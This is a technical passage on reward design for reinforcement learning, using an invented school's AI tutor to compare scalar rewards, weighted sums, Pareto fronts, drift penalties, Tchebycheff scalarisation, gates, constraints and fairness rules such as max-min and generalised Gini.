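Maximising the lowest group gain passes the test because group B gains no more than group A under any of the four styles, so the school can reward group B's gain alone. If the school added a remedial style under which group B gained more than group A, this goal would no longer pass.

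Rule 1 would pass with a floor of 5 or 12 points. Every style meets a floor of 5, so the rule would amount to maximising the mean. No style reaches a floor of 12. Skalse and Abate's version ranks policies below the floor by how close they come to it, so the rule would then amount to maximising group B's gain. The rule fails with a floor of 8 because some styles meet it and others do not.

Maximising the mean gain passes the test, as does maximising any fixed weighted sum of the group gains. Minimising the gap also passes in this school, because group A's gain is never below group B's, so the gap is always A's gain minus B's. However, the resulting reward falls by a point for every point that group A gains, which encourages levelling down. If either group could be ahead, the gap would no longer be a fixed weighted sum, and minimising it would fail the test.

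The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. He assumed that each member's preferences and the group's preferences have utility functions, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the members are groups of learners, a designer who uses a single reward can express a concern for equity only by giving some groups more weight than others.

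Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, which is a high standard. It is easier to write a reward that only makes one chosen policy optimal. If that policy always does the same thing in the same situation, the designer can give a reward of 0 for each action it would take and −1 for any other. But the designer must already know the best behaviour to do this. Training also rarely finds the best policy, so a useful reward must rank imperfect policies correctly too.

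In 2022, Shuwa Miura used another standard, which divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Miura proved that setting limits on several rewards can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones in some cases where maximising a single reward cannot. Bowling and colleagues accept this result but point out that each goal that requires several rewards breaks at least one of the axioms.

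### The dispute over scalar reward

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is enough to produce most of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. They acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but said a scalar "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They saw multi-objective learning as a method for special cases that a general solution would also cover.

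Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. A method that handles lists can therefore handle a single reward, but the reverse is not true. They also objected that weighted sums exclude some trade-offs and cannot represent lexicographic priorities. Their other main argument was that an agent that receives separate scores, unlike one that receives only the total, can learn about objectives that currently carry little weight, and so adjust quickly when priorities change.

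Vamplew and colleagues also make a weaker argument from biology. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that one signal could not combine the two. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also argues against scalar reward, but accepts that having several drives does not rule it out, because weights that depend on circumstances can become part of the state, the information on which the reward depends. For example, a tutor's reward can give more weight to exam practice in the week before an exam if the state includes the date.

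Skalse and Abate's theorem settles part of the dispute. Silver and colleagues were right that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but if a goal depends only on expected totals, a single reward can represent it only when it is such a combination. The remaining disagreement is over whether the goals this excludes are worth having.

### Are the excluded goals defective?

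One defence of the reward hypothesis is that a goal that breaks the axioms is faulty, so nothing is lost if a reward can't express it. This is convincing for the transitivity axiom. A school that prefers P to R, R to Q and Q to P has circular preferences, and it needs to resolve them before it trains a system.

The case against Rule 1 is that it can favor a plan before a coin toss and reject it afterward. Suppose the school tosses one coin for everyone and uses P on heads and Q on tails. Before the toss, Rule 1 ranks this plan above using R instead of P on heads. But if the coin lands heads, Group B can expect only 5 points, and Rule 1 then requires the school to switch to R.

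This violates a condition that Bowling and colleagues call sequential consistency, which says that what is best after some event should not depend on things that might have happened but didn't. They compare violating it to preferring $110 in 101 days over $100 in 100 days, but then taking the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. Independence implies sequential consistency, which they think is much harder to reject.

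This argument is strong when one coin toss decides the teaching style for the whole school. It is weaker if the school teaches half of each group in style P and the other half in style Q. Real learners then get the results under Q, and group B actually gains 8 points on average. There is good reason for a rule about the group's average to count those results, even when deciding how to teach someone in the other half. A floor set for individuals could still rule the plan out.

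People also violate the independence axiom in choices that have nothing to do with groups. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of one million from each option in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million too. Abel and colleagues take the paradox as a sign that the axiom excludes goals that are sensitive to risk. Bowling and colleagues answer a broader form of this objection by distinguishing people's goals from their often irrational behaviour in pursuing them.

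Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend in this way. The economist Robert Aumann criticised it in 1962 because it requires so much of the person who holds the preferences. A school does not contradict itself if it can't say how much of one group's learning is worth a given amount of another's. Assigning a weight would produce an answer, but the answer would be determined by the weight rather than by a preference the school already had.

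### What more memory can repair

Violations of temporal indifference are the easiest to fix. If a goal meets the first four axioms, a designer can always reward each step by the change it makes to the utility of the whole history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

This reward may need a complete memory of the interaction, but often a small addition to the state is enough. For the rule about worked solutions, the state only has to record whether the learner has tried the problem. Some researchers do this with a reward machine, a simple automaton that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached.

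*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that some goals cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest step. In one type of goal, the right action in one situation depends on what the policy does in another. Suppose a tutor may teach fractions with diagrams or with number lines, as long as it uses the same method in both of two lessons. In the second lesson, whichever method the tutor used in the first must earn more than the other. A reward that ignores the first lesson cannot ensure this, but one that records the earlier method can.

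A single reward can also fail to express an attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate considered a designer who wants to make an agent cautious by giving each extra unit of total reward less value than the one before. They proved that no new set of step rewards can do this for every possible history if the discount factor, which multiplies the weight of each successive step, is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. But the designer can keep a running total of reward in the state and apply the diminishing values to that total. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk is therefore correct if the state contains enough information.

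These repairs often require no extra work for language models, because the reward usually comes at the end, when the scoring procedure has the complete history. A designer who rewards each of the tutor's turns separately has to be more careful.

Memory does not help with goals about things that never happen. A designer might want a tutor that would refuse to reveal an answer under pressure, even if no learner pushes for one in training. Two tutors that differ only in whether they would refuse produce identical dialogues, so they get identical rewards. To distinguish them, the designer has to add training dialogues in which learners push for the answer.

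Goals about what is possible cause a related problem. A school may want learners always to be able to reach a human teacher, whether or not they do. Skalse and Abate show that a designer can write an ordinary reward for such a goal in any one known environment, for instance by listing the situations in which learners can't reach a teacher and penalising each one. But that list would be wrong on a platform with different menus and staffing.

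Remembering more of a dialogue does not fix Rule 1 either, because the floor applies to group B's average. The designer would have to score more people at once. Suppose the school gives one reward for a whole year group, equal to the mean gain if group B gained at least 8 points on average and zero otherwise. Teaching half of each group in style P and half in style Q then earns 15.2, R earns 14.4, and P alone earns zero.

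The year-group reward meets the first four axioms, but it expresses a slightly different goal from Rule 1. If the school tossed one coin for everyone, the reward would be 0 on heads and 13.4 on tails, an average of 6.7, even though group B's expected gain would be exactly 8. This is because the reward applies the floor to group B's actual gain rather than its expected gain, which is probably what most schools would want. But it provides only one number for training on 100 learners' dialogues, and that number doesn't show which dialogues helped.

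## What weights can and cannot select

If a goal depends only on expected totals, a designer who wants to train on one reward has to use a weighted sum or something equivalent, and still has to choose the weights. In the invented school, small changes to a weight tend to make no difference until the weight passes a threshold. The outcome then changes abruptly, without passing through a series of slightly different compromises.

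### Trying every weight

Suppose the school gives weight w to the mean gain and 1 − w to group B's gain, with w between 0 and 1. Style P has a mean gain of 17 points and a group B gain of 5, so its total is 17w + 5(1 − w), or 5 + 12w. The same calculation gives 11 + 2.4w for Q and 8 + 6.4w for R. Style S has a total of 5 at every weight, which is always lower than Q's.

| Weight on the mean | P | Q | R | Winner |
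|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 11 | 8 | Q |
| 0.5 | 11 | 12.2 | 11.2 | Q |
| 0.625 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12 | P and Q tie |
| 0.75 | 14 | 12.8 | 12.8 | P |
| 1 | 17 | 13.4 | 14.4 | P |

No weight selects R, because it beats Q only if w is above 0.75 and beats P only if w is below about 0.54. R comes closest at w = 0.625, where it is half a point behind. A school that prefers R as a compromise can't get it by trying more weights.

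The winner changes from Q to P at w = 0.625. Raising w from 0.62 to 0.63 therefore cuts group B's gain from 11 points to 5 and raises the mean from 13.4 to 17. Q wins at every weight below 0.625, so a designer who tested only 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 might conclude that the weights hardly matter.

A weight of 0.625 on the mean also favours group A less than it seems to, because the mean already includes group B. The mean is 0.8 times group A's gain plus 0.2 times group B's, so at w = 0.625 the total is half of group A's gain plus half of group B's. Group A has four times as many learners, so each learner in group B counts four times as much as each learner in group A, and six times as much at w = 0.5.

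### Policies that use chance

The usual explanation for R's failure is that R lies in a dent in the Pareto front between P and Q, as the tram did between the taxi and walking. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to avoid fixed weights, which they say "provably" miss such parts of the front.

The explanation is correct if the school must pick one style and always use it, but not if the tutor may pick a style at random and the school cares only about average scores. Using P and Q half the time each matches R's 8 points for group B and gives a higher mean, so R is no longer Pareto optimal and the school loses nothing when the weighted sum excludes it.

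Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds generally. If policies may use chance, the set of expected scores they can reach is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so every Pareto optimal policy is best for some choice of weights. Researchers had believed otherwise for more than a decade. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, showed that the set also has flat sides and a finite number of corners, and that if every weight is above zero, the policies that weighted sums can select are exactly the Pareto optimal ones.

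Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), contain a short proof. Like Skalse and Abate's proof, it uses how often a policy takes each action. The possible frequencies form a convex set with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never chooses actions at random. Expected scores are sums of these frequencies multiplied by fixed rewards, so the set of scores is also convex and flat-sided.

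An example from Lu, Herman and Yu has two situations with two possible actions in each. Starting from the first situation, the four deterministic policies earn (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). None of them beats another on both scores, yet no weights select (10, 2.5), because a mix of the policies that earn (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) can earn 10 on the first score and 4.5 on the second.

A tutor could produce such a mix by tossing a coin before each dialogue and following one policy throughout. Grand-Clément shows that a single policy can do the same without the coin by weighting the two original policies, at each step, by how likely each was to have produced the dialogue so far. Suppose P opens with a worked solution in 90% of dialogues and Q in 30%. An even mix opens with one in 60%. After that opening, P is three times as likely as Q to be the source, so the mix continues in style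 P with a probability of 75%. A language model receives the earlier dialogue as input at every step, so it could in principle learn this behaviour.

### Where convexity can fail

The result depends on chance, which many systems let a developer remove after training by making the model always choose its most probable next word. A tutor trained to mix P and Q could then use the same style in every similar dialogue, and its average scores could be very different from those in training.

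Lu, Wang and colleagues also argue that a language model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way. This can make the best policy hard to find, but it does not by itself put dents in the front. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) studies a training problem that is non-convex in the policy's probabilities but convex in how often the policy takes each action. However, the proofs assume that any policy is available, and a network too small to represent some mixes may reach a set of scores that does have dents.

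The same teaching move can affect different groups of learners differently. Grand-Clément covers this case with an abstract example, adapted here to tutoring. Suppose a diagram works only for type 1 learners and a number line only for type 2 learners, and the tutor doesn't know which type it is teaching. Success earns 1 point with type 1 and 4 points with type 2, and each turn of delay halves the points.

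| Tutor's rule | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the diagram | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin every turn | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Diagram first, then number line | 1 | 2 |
| Number line first, then diagram | 0.5 | 4 |
| Even mix of the two orders | 0.75 | 3 |

The even mix does better for both types than tossing a coin at every turn, because a tutor that remembers the failed move doesn't repeat it. With such groups, the set of reachable scores is still convex if the tutor can use the dialogue so far. But finding the best policy is NP-hard, even with two groups and equal weights, so no known method is fast in every case. Even if the right weights exist, training may not find the policy they define.

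### Average scores and single sessions

A school may care about each session as well as the average. Suppose every session with a group B learner must produce a gain of at least 8 points, and each style produces exactly the gains listed for it. The even mix of P and Q, which made R look inferior, fails this requirement in half of these sessions because P gives only 5 points. Q and R both meet it in every session, and R has the higher mean gain, so R is the best choice for this school.

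The order of averaging matters here, as it did in the coin toss between the taxi and walking. The mix's average gain reaches 8 points, but its sessions fall short of 8 by an average of 1.5 points. Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*, study goals that apply a non-linear rule to each complete run before averaging. Their method chooses actions based on the current time and the reward collected so far, because the value of another point may depend on how many the learner already has.

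An ordinary reward can include such a rule if it scores each finished session separately. No weighting of the average gain and group B's average gain can express the rule, because averages don't show how each session went.

How much this matters depends on whether the tutor tosses a coin for each session or once per learner. With a toss for each of 20 sessions, a learner's average gain per session will usually be close to 8 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. With one toss per learner, half of group B gains 5 points in every session and the other half gains 11. The weighted sum gives both arrangements the same reward, though few schools would consider them equally fair.

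### Ties and the drift penalty

Even a school that cares only about averages has trouble selecting the even mix. At w = 0.625, P, Q and all their mixes score 12.5, so the reward provides no reason to choose the even mix, which gives group B 8 points, over one that gives it 6 or 10. At any other weight, either P or Q alone scores highest. The theorem guarantees only that the even mix is among the best policies for some weight.

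The same problem arises on every flat side of a front. In the example from Lu, Herman and Yu, a policy that is not a corner can win only if the weight on the first score is exactly 1/6 or 1/2. They conclude that a designer could not find such weights in practice, and that an algorithm given one would return an arbitrary policy from the tied set. Measurement error makes this worse. If the school overestimated P's mean gain by 0.1 points, the weight that produces a tie would move from 0.625 to about 0.619.

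The drift penalty removes the tie. Treat each style as one possible answer. Write qᵢ for its share of dialogues in the starting model, pᵢ for its share after training and sᵢ for its weighted total. Training then maximises

Σ pᵢsᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where the shares must add up to one. At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one style to another can't raise the result. The derivative with respect to each share,

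sᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − β,

must therefore be the same for every style. Rearranging shows that ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) equals sᵢ/β plus a constant, and so

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(sᵢ/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to one.

With β = 1, w = 0.625 and equal starting shares for P, Q and R, after training P and Q each appear in about 38% of dialogues and R in about 23%, although R never has the highest total. S would get less than 0.1%. Group B's expected gain is 8 points, and the mean gain is about 15.0, slightly below the 15.2 of the even mix.

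The penalty also makes the result change gradually with w again, instead of switching abruptly. The next table shows what happens when w rises from 0.62 to 0.63 for several values of β.

| β | Group B's gain at w = 0.62 | Group B's gain at w = 0.63 | R's share at w = 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10.95 | 5.05 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.70 | 7.30 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 8.06 | 7.94 | 23% |

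Lu, Herman and Yu proved a similar result for a bonus for random behaviour, which has the same effect as a drift penalty with equal starting shares. With this bonus, each weight leads to a single pair of scores, which changes smoothly with the weight. When they trained a simulated one-legged robot, stronger bonuses made training faster and steadier, but the strongest one they tried lowered the robot's final performance.

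A penalty also makes the result depend on the starting model, so two developers can use the same weights and get very different tutors. If the starting model used P in 80% of dialogues and Q and R in 10% each, then with β = 1 and w = 0.625 the trained tutor would use P in 83% of dialogues, and group B would gain only 5.8 points. The school would have to lower w to about 0.41 to give P and Q equal shares.

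### Spacing the weights

A school might want to see a range of tutors before choosing one. The standard approach is to train one for each of several evenly spaced weights, but even weights rarely give evenly spaced scores. Jiang and colleagues worked out how fast the scores move as the weight changes. When the policy chooses once among a fixed set of options, as in the school, the speed is

√(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂) / β.

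Here r₁ and r₂ are an option's two scores, and Var is the variance of their difference across the options the policy uses. The formula measures distance in the two scores after subtracting the drift penalty from each.

In the school with β = 1, the speed is about 13 at w = 0.625 and 0.9 at w = 0, so a small change in the weight moves the scores about 14 times as far near the switch as at zero. This is because the variance is higher near the switch. At w = 0, the tutor uses Q 95% of the time, while at w = 0.625 it divides its dialogues among three styles with very different scores.

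SURF, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, starts with evenly spaced weights and briefly trains a policy for each. It measures the distances between neighbouring policies' scores, uses them to choose new weights whose policies should be evenly spaced along the front, and repeats. In a task where a submarine must find valuable treasure quickly, the largest gap between neighbouring policies was 17 times the smallest with even weights and 1.45 times with SURF. SURF also more than doubled the hypervolume, which is the size of the region of score combinations that are no worse than a fixed poor result and that at least one policy matches or beats. In a task that balances fishing against collecting wood, the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest fell from 1.75 to 1.12, but the hypervolume hardly changed.

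They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward model for quality and another for faithfulness to the facts. The gap ratio fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but it varied a lot between test batches of 64 prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Hypervolume rose by 7%, which is less than the standard deviation between batches. The test is therefore stronger evidence that SURF spaces models evenly than that it improves them. SURF's theory covers only two objectives and assumes that scores change smoothly with the weight. Without a drift penalty, the school would still find only P and Q.

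### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation, also spelled Chebyshev, judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall instead of its weighted total. The designer first finds the best possible score on each objective separately. In the school, these are 17 for the mean and 11 for group B. With weight λ on the mean, the rule then selects the policy with the smallest value of

max { λ(17 − mean gain), (1 − λ)(11 − group B's gain) }.

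Qiu and colleagues also add a tiny constant to each best score, which makes no practical difference here.

At λ = 0.5, P scores 3, Q scores 1.8 and R scores 1.5, so R wins with the lowest score. If the school must use one style throughout, R wins for every λ between about 0.45 and 0.70. P loses because it leaves group B so far below 11 that its high mean can't make up for it.

If the tutor can mix styles, mixes of P and Q beat R again, but each λ now selects a single mix. Using P more often brings the mean gain closer to 17 and moves group B's gain further from 11, and the best mix makes the two weighted shortfalls equal. At λ = 0.5, the best mix uses P in 37.5% of dialogues, for a mean gain of 14.75 and a group B gain of 8.75. At λ = 0.625, where the weighted sum gave a tie, Tchebycheff scalarisation selects the even mix.

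Qiu and colleagues proved that this rule can find every Pareto optimal policy, whether or not the policy chooses actions at random. For some weights, it can also select a policy even though another does better on one objective and equally well on the rest. The researchers prefer it to the weighted sum mainly because it gives the designer more control over which policy training produces.

That control requires more work, and the designer needs the best score on each objective, which may mean training a separate policy for each. The rule also applies to averages, so a program can't use it to score a single dialogue. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm gets around this by training on a weighted sum and repeatedly moving weight towards the objective with the larger weighted shortfall. In the school, this would make the tutor alternate between P and Q, and choosing at random among the policies from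 all the rounds would approximate the desired mix. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much experience. This guarantee covers problems with a limited number of situations and actions. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Tchebycheff weights for non-convex objectives, but aims only for policies that no small adjustment can improve on every objective at once.

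In practice, Tchebycheff scalarisation does not always find more policies. Shah and Jeewa (*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, 2025) compared it with the weighted sum on a submarine task whose front had ten known points. They trained with 11 weightings and repeated the experiment ten times. The weighted sum found two points, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, and Tchebycheff scalarisation found three. Pareto Q-Learning, which keeps track of several trade-offs at once instead of merging the scores, found nine.

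These results fit the corrected claim about dents, because the methods searched for policies that make no random choices. One of the ten points has a treasure score of 6.78 and a time penalty of 7.46. Going for the most valuable treasure on 33% of trips and the nearest one on the rest would give the same average treasure score with an average time penalty of only 3.5. If only averages mattered, the original point would not be on the front, but a captain who makes a single trip has more reason to choose it.

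In a second task, however, in which an agent collects three kinds of object from four rooms, the weighted sum did better, with a hypervolume of 71 against 49 for Tchebycheff scalarisation. Neither method found more than 14 different solutions from 64 weightings. These weak results don't contradict the proof by Qiu and colleagues, which is about a policy's overall averages, because Shah and Jeewa applied both rules to estimated scores at each step. But they do show that training with a rule may not find a policy that the rule can select in theory.

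### Changing the weights during training

Poor training may explain some of the failures that researchers attribute to weighted sums. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) kept the weighted sum but applied the weights later in each update, after calculating a separate training signal for each objective. They also encouraged the policy to behave differently under different weights. On a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, their method's hypervolume was about two and a half times that of the best of five other methods, and on a one-legged robot it was 13% higher. They attribute the gains to better optimisation within the limits of weighted sums.

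Lu, Wang and colleagues changed the weights during training instead. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, short answers and clear reasoning. Their main method starts with equal weights and compares the parameter changes that would improve each objective. An objective gains weight if the change that helps it is large and also helps the others. In their run, the weight on short answers soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy, which took longer to learn.

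With group-relative training, this method reached 83.6% accuracy, and its answers averaged 650 tokens (words or parts of words) with a clarity score of 0.98. The three fixed weightings reached 83.0% to 83.6% accuracy, but their answers averaged 831 to 861 tokens, with clarity scores of 0.95 to 0.96. Changing the weights also reduced the training needed to reach the best trade-offs from 71.5 steps to 62.6. With another training algorithm, the method gave shorter and clearer answers than any fixed weighting, but its accuracy was 82%, compared with 83% for the best fixed weighting.

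The advantage of changing weights over fixed ones may be smaller than this comparison suggests. In a separate experiment in the same paper, with a different learning-rate schedule, a fixed weighting that favoured short and clear answers reached 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.97, almost the same result as the changing weights. The paper also tests a simpler method, which keeps the designer's weights and increases the whole reward when the model finds a new trade-off. This method saved almost no training steps and lowered accuracy in some settings.

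The main method also does not account for which objectives the designer cares about most. For a tutor, it could move weight away from group B's gain because that objective had little in common with the others. The tutor would then no longer be trained on the weights a school had chosen to protect group B. Lu, Wang and colleagues found only limited gains when the objectives clearly conflicted. They saw this in two models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter answers consistently came with lower accuracy.

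## Using floors, gates and constraints instead of weights

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can make up for a shortfall on any other. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that a high score on one objective can then hide a severe violation of another. A school might accept slightly slower replies in exchange for better explanations, but it would not accept a tutor that insults pupils, however good its explanations were. Several other rules for combining objectives limit or prevent such trade-offs.

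### When a gain should not offset a loss

Letting a gain compensate for a loss is hardest to defend when one person gets the gain and another bears the loss. Bao and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who asks for a quick briefing about a suspected leak of a contractor's spreadsheet. A faster briefing helps the board, but any breach of privacy harms the patients. Similarly, extra points for learner group A do not help group B.

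Letting a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another also fails when one objective is a precondition for the other. A clear explanation of a wrong method does not help a pupil, and making it clearer may do harm.

A very large weight can prevent some of these exchanges. If safety and helpfulness both run from 0 to 1 and safety has a weight of 10, a fall of more than 0.1 in safety lowers the total reward by more than helpfulness can raise it. But the same weight applies when all the answers are acceptable. A rise in safety from 0.95 to 0.99 would outweigh a loss of 0.3 in helpfulness, and the model might become bland for no good reason. A minimum standard avoids this because it treats all scores above the minimum alike.

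Bao and colleagues also tested how four current models handle conflicts between objectives, disagreements between the people affected, and missing information. Only 13.7% of 364 responses fully met their standard, which included noticing the problem and choosing a suitable way to handle it. The test suggests that models often miss such cases, but it did not compare training that uses hard limits with training that uses weights.

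### Gates

A gate gives an answer its normal reward only if the answer meets a condition:

R = r if the answer passes, and R = c if it fails,

where c is a fixed low score, often zero. Gates suit conditions that a program or an AI judge can check on a single answer, such as whether the tutor revealed the solution before the pupil had tried the problem. The score for failing must be lower than any score for passing. If r can be negative and c is zero, a model can sometimes earn more by failing.

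In the invented school, groups A and B gain 20 and 5 points under style P, 14 and 11 under Q, 16 and 8 under R, and 5 each under S. The year-group reward described earlier is a gate, because it was zero unless group B gained at least 8 points. If the school applies this gate each time it uses a style, R wins, which could not happen under any weighting. An even mix of P and Q no longer beats R, because P always fails the gate.

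Even with a gate, good answers can make up for failures, because training still maximises an average. Suppose one tutor fails the gate in 10% of its answers and scores 0.95 on the rest, while another never fails and always scores 0.8. If a failed answer receives a reward of c = 0, the first tutor averages 0.855 and ranks above the second. If c = −1, it averages 0.755 and ranks below. The designer still has to decide how bad a failure is, because c acts as a weight on the probability of failing.

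Gates also give no credit for improvement that stops short of passing. If every answer in a rollout group fails, all the advantages are zero, even if some answers nearly passed. A designer can give partial credit for near misses, as long as it stays below the lowest passing score.

### Constraints with an adjustable multiplier

A constraint sets a minimum for one average score while training maximises another. Suppose the school wants the highest mean gain M for which group B's average gain B is at least 8. The usual method is to train on

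M + λ(B − 8)

and adjust the multiplier λ along the way. The training program raises λ when group B falls short of 8 points and lowers it when group B exceeds 8, but never takes it below zero.

For example, suppose λ starts at 0.5 and, after each round, rises by a tenth of any shortfall or falls by a tenth of any surplus. P scores 17 − 1.5 = 15.5 and Q scores 13.4 + 1.5 = 14.9, so the tutor uses P. Group B gains 5 points, which is 3 too few, so λ rises to 0.8. Now P scores 14.6 and Q scores 15.8, so the tutor switches to Q. Group B gains 11 points, and λ returns to 0.5. The tutor keeps alternating, and choosing at random among its past policies gives the even mix of P and Q, which meets the floor exactly.

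P and Q tie at λ = 0.6, which is the same exchange rate as a weight of 0.625 on the mean. A constraint on averages is therefore still a weighted sum, but the designer states the floor in points of learning and the program finds the weight. If the school must use one style throughout, R is the right choice because it has the highest mean of the styles that meet the floor. The multiplier method will not find R, because R scores 14.4 at every λ, while the better of P and Q always scores at least 15.2.

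Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, apply the method to many groups at once. Each group g has its own multiplier λ_g, and the reward on each step is

r + Σ λ_g (r·m_g − α/H),

where m_g is 1 if the step benefits group g and 0 if it does not, α is the floor on a group's total reward, and H is the number of steps. Their algorithm, FairFictRL, runs as a game between two programs. A learner finds the best policy for the current multipliers, and a regulator puts the largest allowed multiplier on the group that is furthest below its floor. Each responds to the average of the other's past choices. The process converges in the limit, though in the worst case it can be extremely slow.

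One test of FairFictRL used a small network in which an agent moves between nodes or stays put. Each step earns a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on which of three groups the node belongs to. Without a floor, the agent goes to a node with a reward of 0.3 and stays there, so the other two groups get almost nothing. With a floor of 0.04 per step for every group, FairFictRL met all three floors after a few rounds.

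That floor lowers the total reward by at least a third. To earn 0.04 per step for the group with the smallest rewards, the agent must spend 40% of its steps there, and the middle group needs another 20%. That leaves 40% for the nodes with the largest rewards, so the total is at most 0.20 per step, compared with 0.3 without a floor. The highest floor that all three groups could reach is about 0.055, which would cut the total to about 0.16. In the experiments, too, the total fell as the floor rose, until every group received the same reward. The toy network exaggerates the conflict because each step can benefit only one group, whereas a better explanation can help everyone.

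Eaton and colleagues also designed algorithms for very large numbers of overlapping groups. A tutor could meet a floor for girls and a floor for pupils from poor families, yet still teach girls from poor families badly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 such combinations. One of the algorithms can search for the worst-off of these groups without checking every combination, provided that a program can solve the search problem efficiently.

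The floors hold only on average over the mixture of policies that the algorithm returns, so a single policy in the mixture may fall far below them. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy can't cancel a shortfall under another. If the school counted shortfalls this way for each style before averaging, the even mix of P and Q would be ruled out, and R would win again.

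### Max-min and ranked priorities

The max-min rule rewards a policy by its lowest score:

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

It selects Q in the invented school, and it suits a designer who wants to help whichever group is worst off but has no particular minimum in mind.

Its weakness is that it ignores everything above the minimum, which is why P and S tie. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, avoid such ties with the generalised Gini rule. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

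The weighted sum G = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ takes the values in order from lowest to highest (v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₙ). The weights are positive and decrease along that order (w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0), so the lowest value gets the largest weight.

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, P scores 9.5, Q 11.9, R 10.4 and S 5. Q still ranks first, but P now ranks above S. Nearly equal weights make the rule close to an average, and putting almost all the weight on the lowest score makes it close to max-min. If each weight is far larger than the next, the rule compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest, and so on.

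The weights belong to positions in the ranking instead of to particular groups, so nobody needs to know in advance which group will be worst off. Moving a point from a better-off group to a worse-off one always raises G, as long as their order doesn't change. Siddique and colleagues show that the best policy may need to use chance, and that the plan that is best at the start may stop being best partway through, as happened with Rule 1 after the coin toss.

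Ranked priorities use each lower objective only to break ties in the higher ones, as Rule 2 did when it put group B's gain first and chose Q. Ranking suits objectives that differ greatly in importance, and Bao and colleagues recommend it as one way to protect hard priorities. However, measured scores almost never tie exactly, so the lower objectives rarely matter. Under Rule 2, an extra 0.01 points for group B would outweigh any loss in the mean.

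Capping the first score solves this. If the school counts group B's gain only up to 8 points, Q and R tie at 8, and R ranks higher because its mean gain is larger. An ordinary reward can approximate this order by adding the capped gain to the mean gain, which gives 22 for P, 21.4 for Q, 22.4 for R and 10 for S. In individual dialogues, each of the first 8 points that a group B learner gains would count six times, because group B makes up a fifth of the learners, and every other point would count once.

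### Diminishing returns

A softer alternative gives each extra point less value than the one before. Multiplying the group gains has this effect, because an extra point makes a bigger proportional difference to a small gain than to a large one. The products are 100 for P, 154 for Q and 128 for R, so Q ranks first.

Adding the logarithms of the group gains gives the same ranking as multiplying the gains. But if the school weights each logarithm by the group's share of learners, the totals are 2.72 for P, 2.59 for Q and 2.63 for R, so P ranks first. The weighted sum counts every learner equally, while the product counts the two groups equally, so each learner in group B counts four times as much as one in group A. Choosing between them means deciding how much each group's gains should count, which the idea of diminishing returns can't settle.

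The other choice is how quickly the returns diminish. Economists often use the function

U(x) = (x^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a), or ln x when a = 1,

where a larger a makes extra points lose value faster. The next table counts every learner equally and applies U to each learner's gain, assuming that learners in the same group gain the same amount. It shows the gain that would be just as good as each style if everyone received it.

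| a | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 13.4 | 14.4 | P |
| 1 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 13.9 | P |
| 2 | 12.5 | 13.28 | 13.33 | R |
| 3 | 10 | 13.2 | 12.6 | Q |

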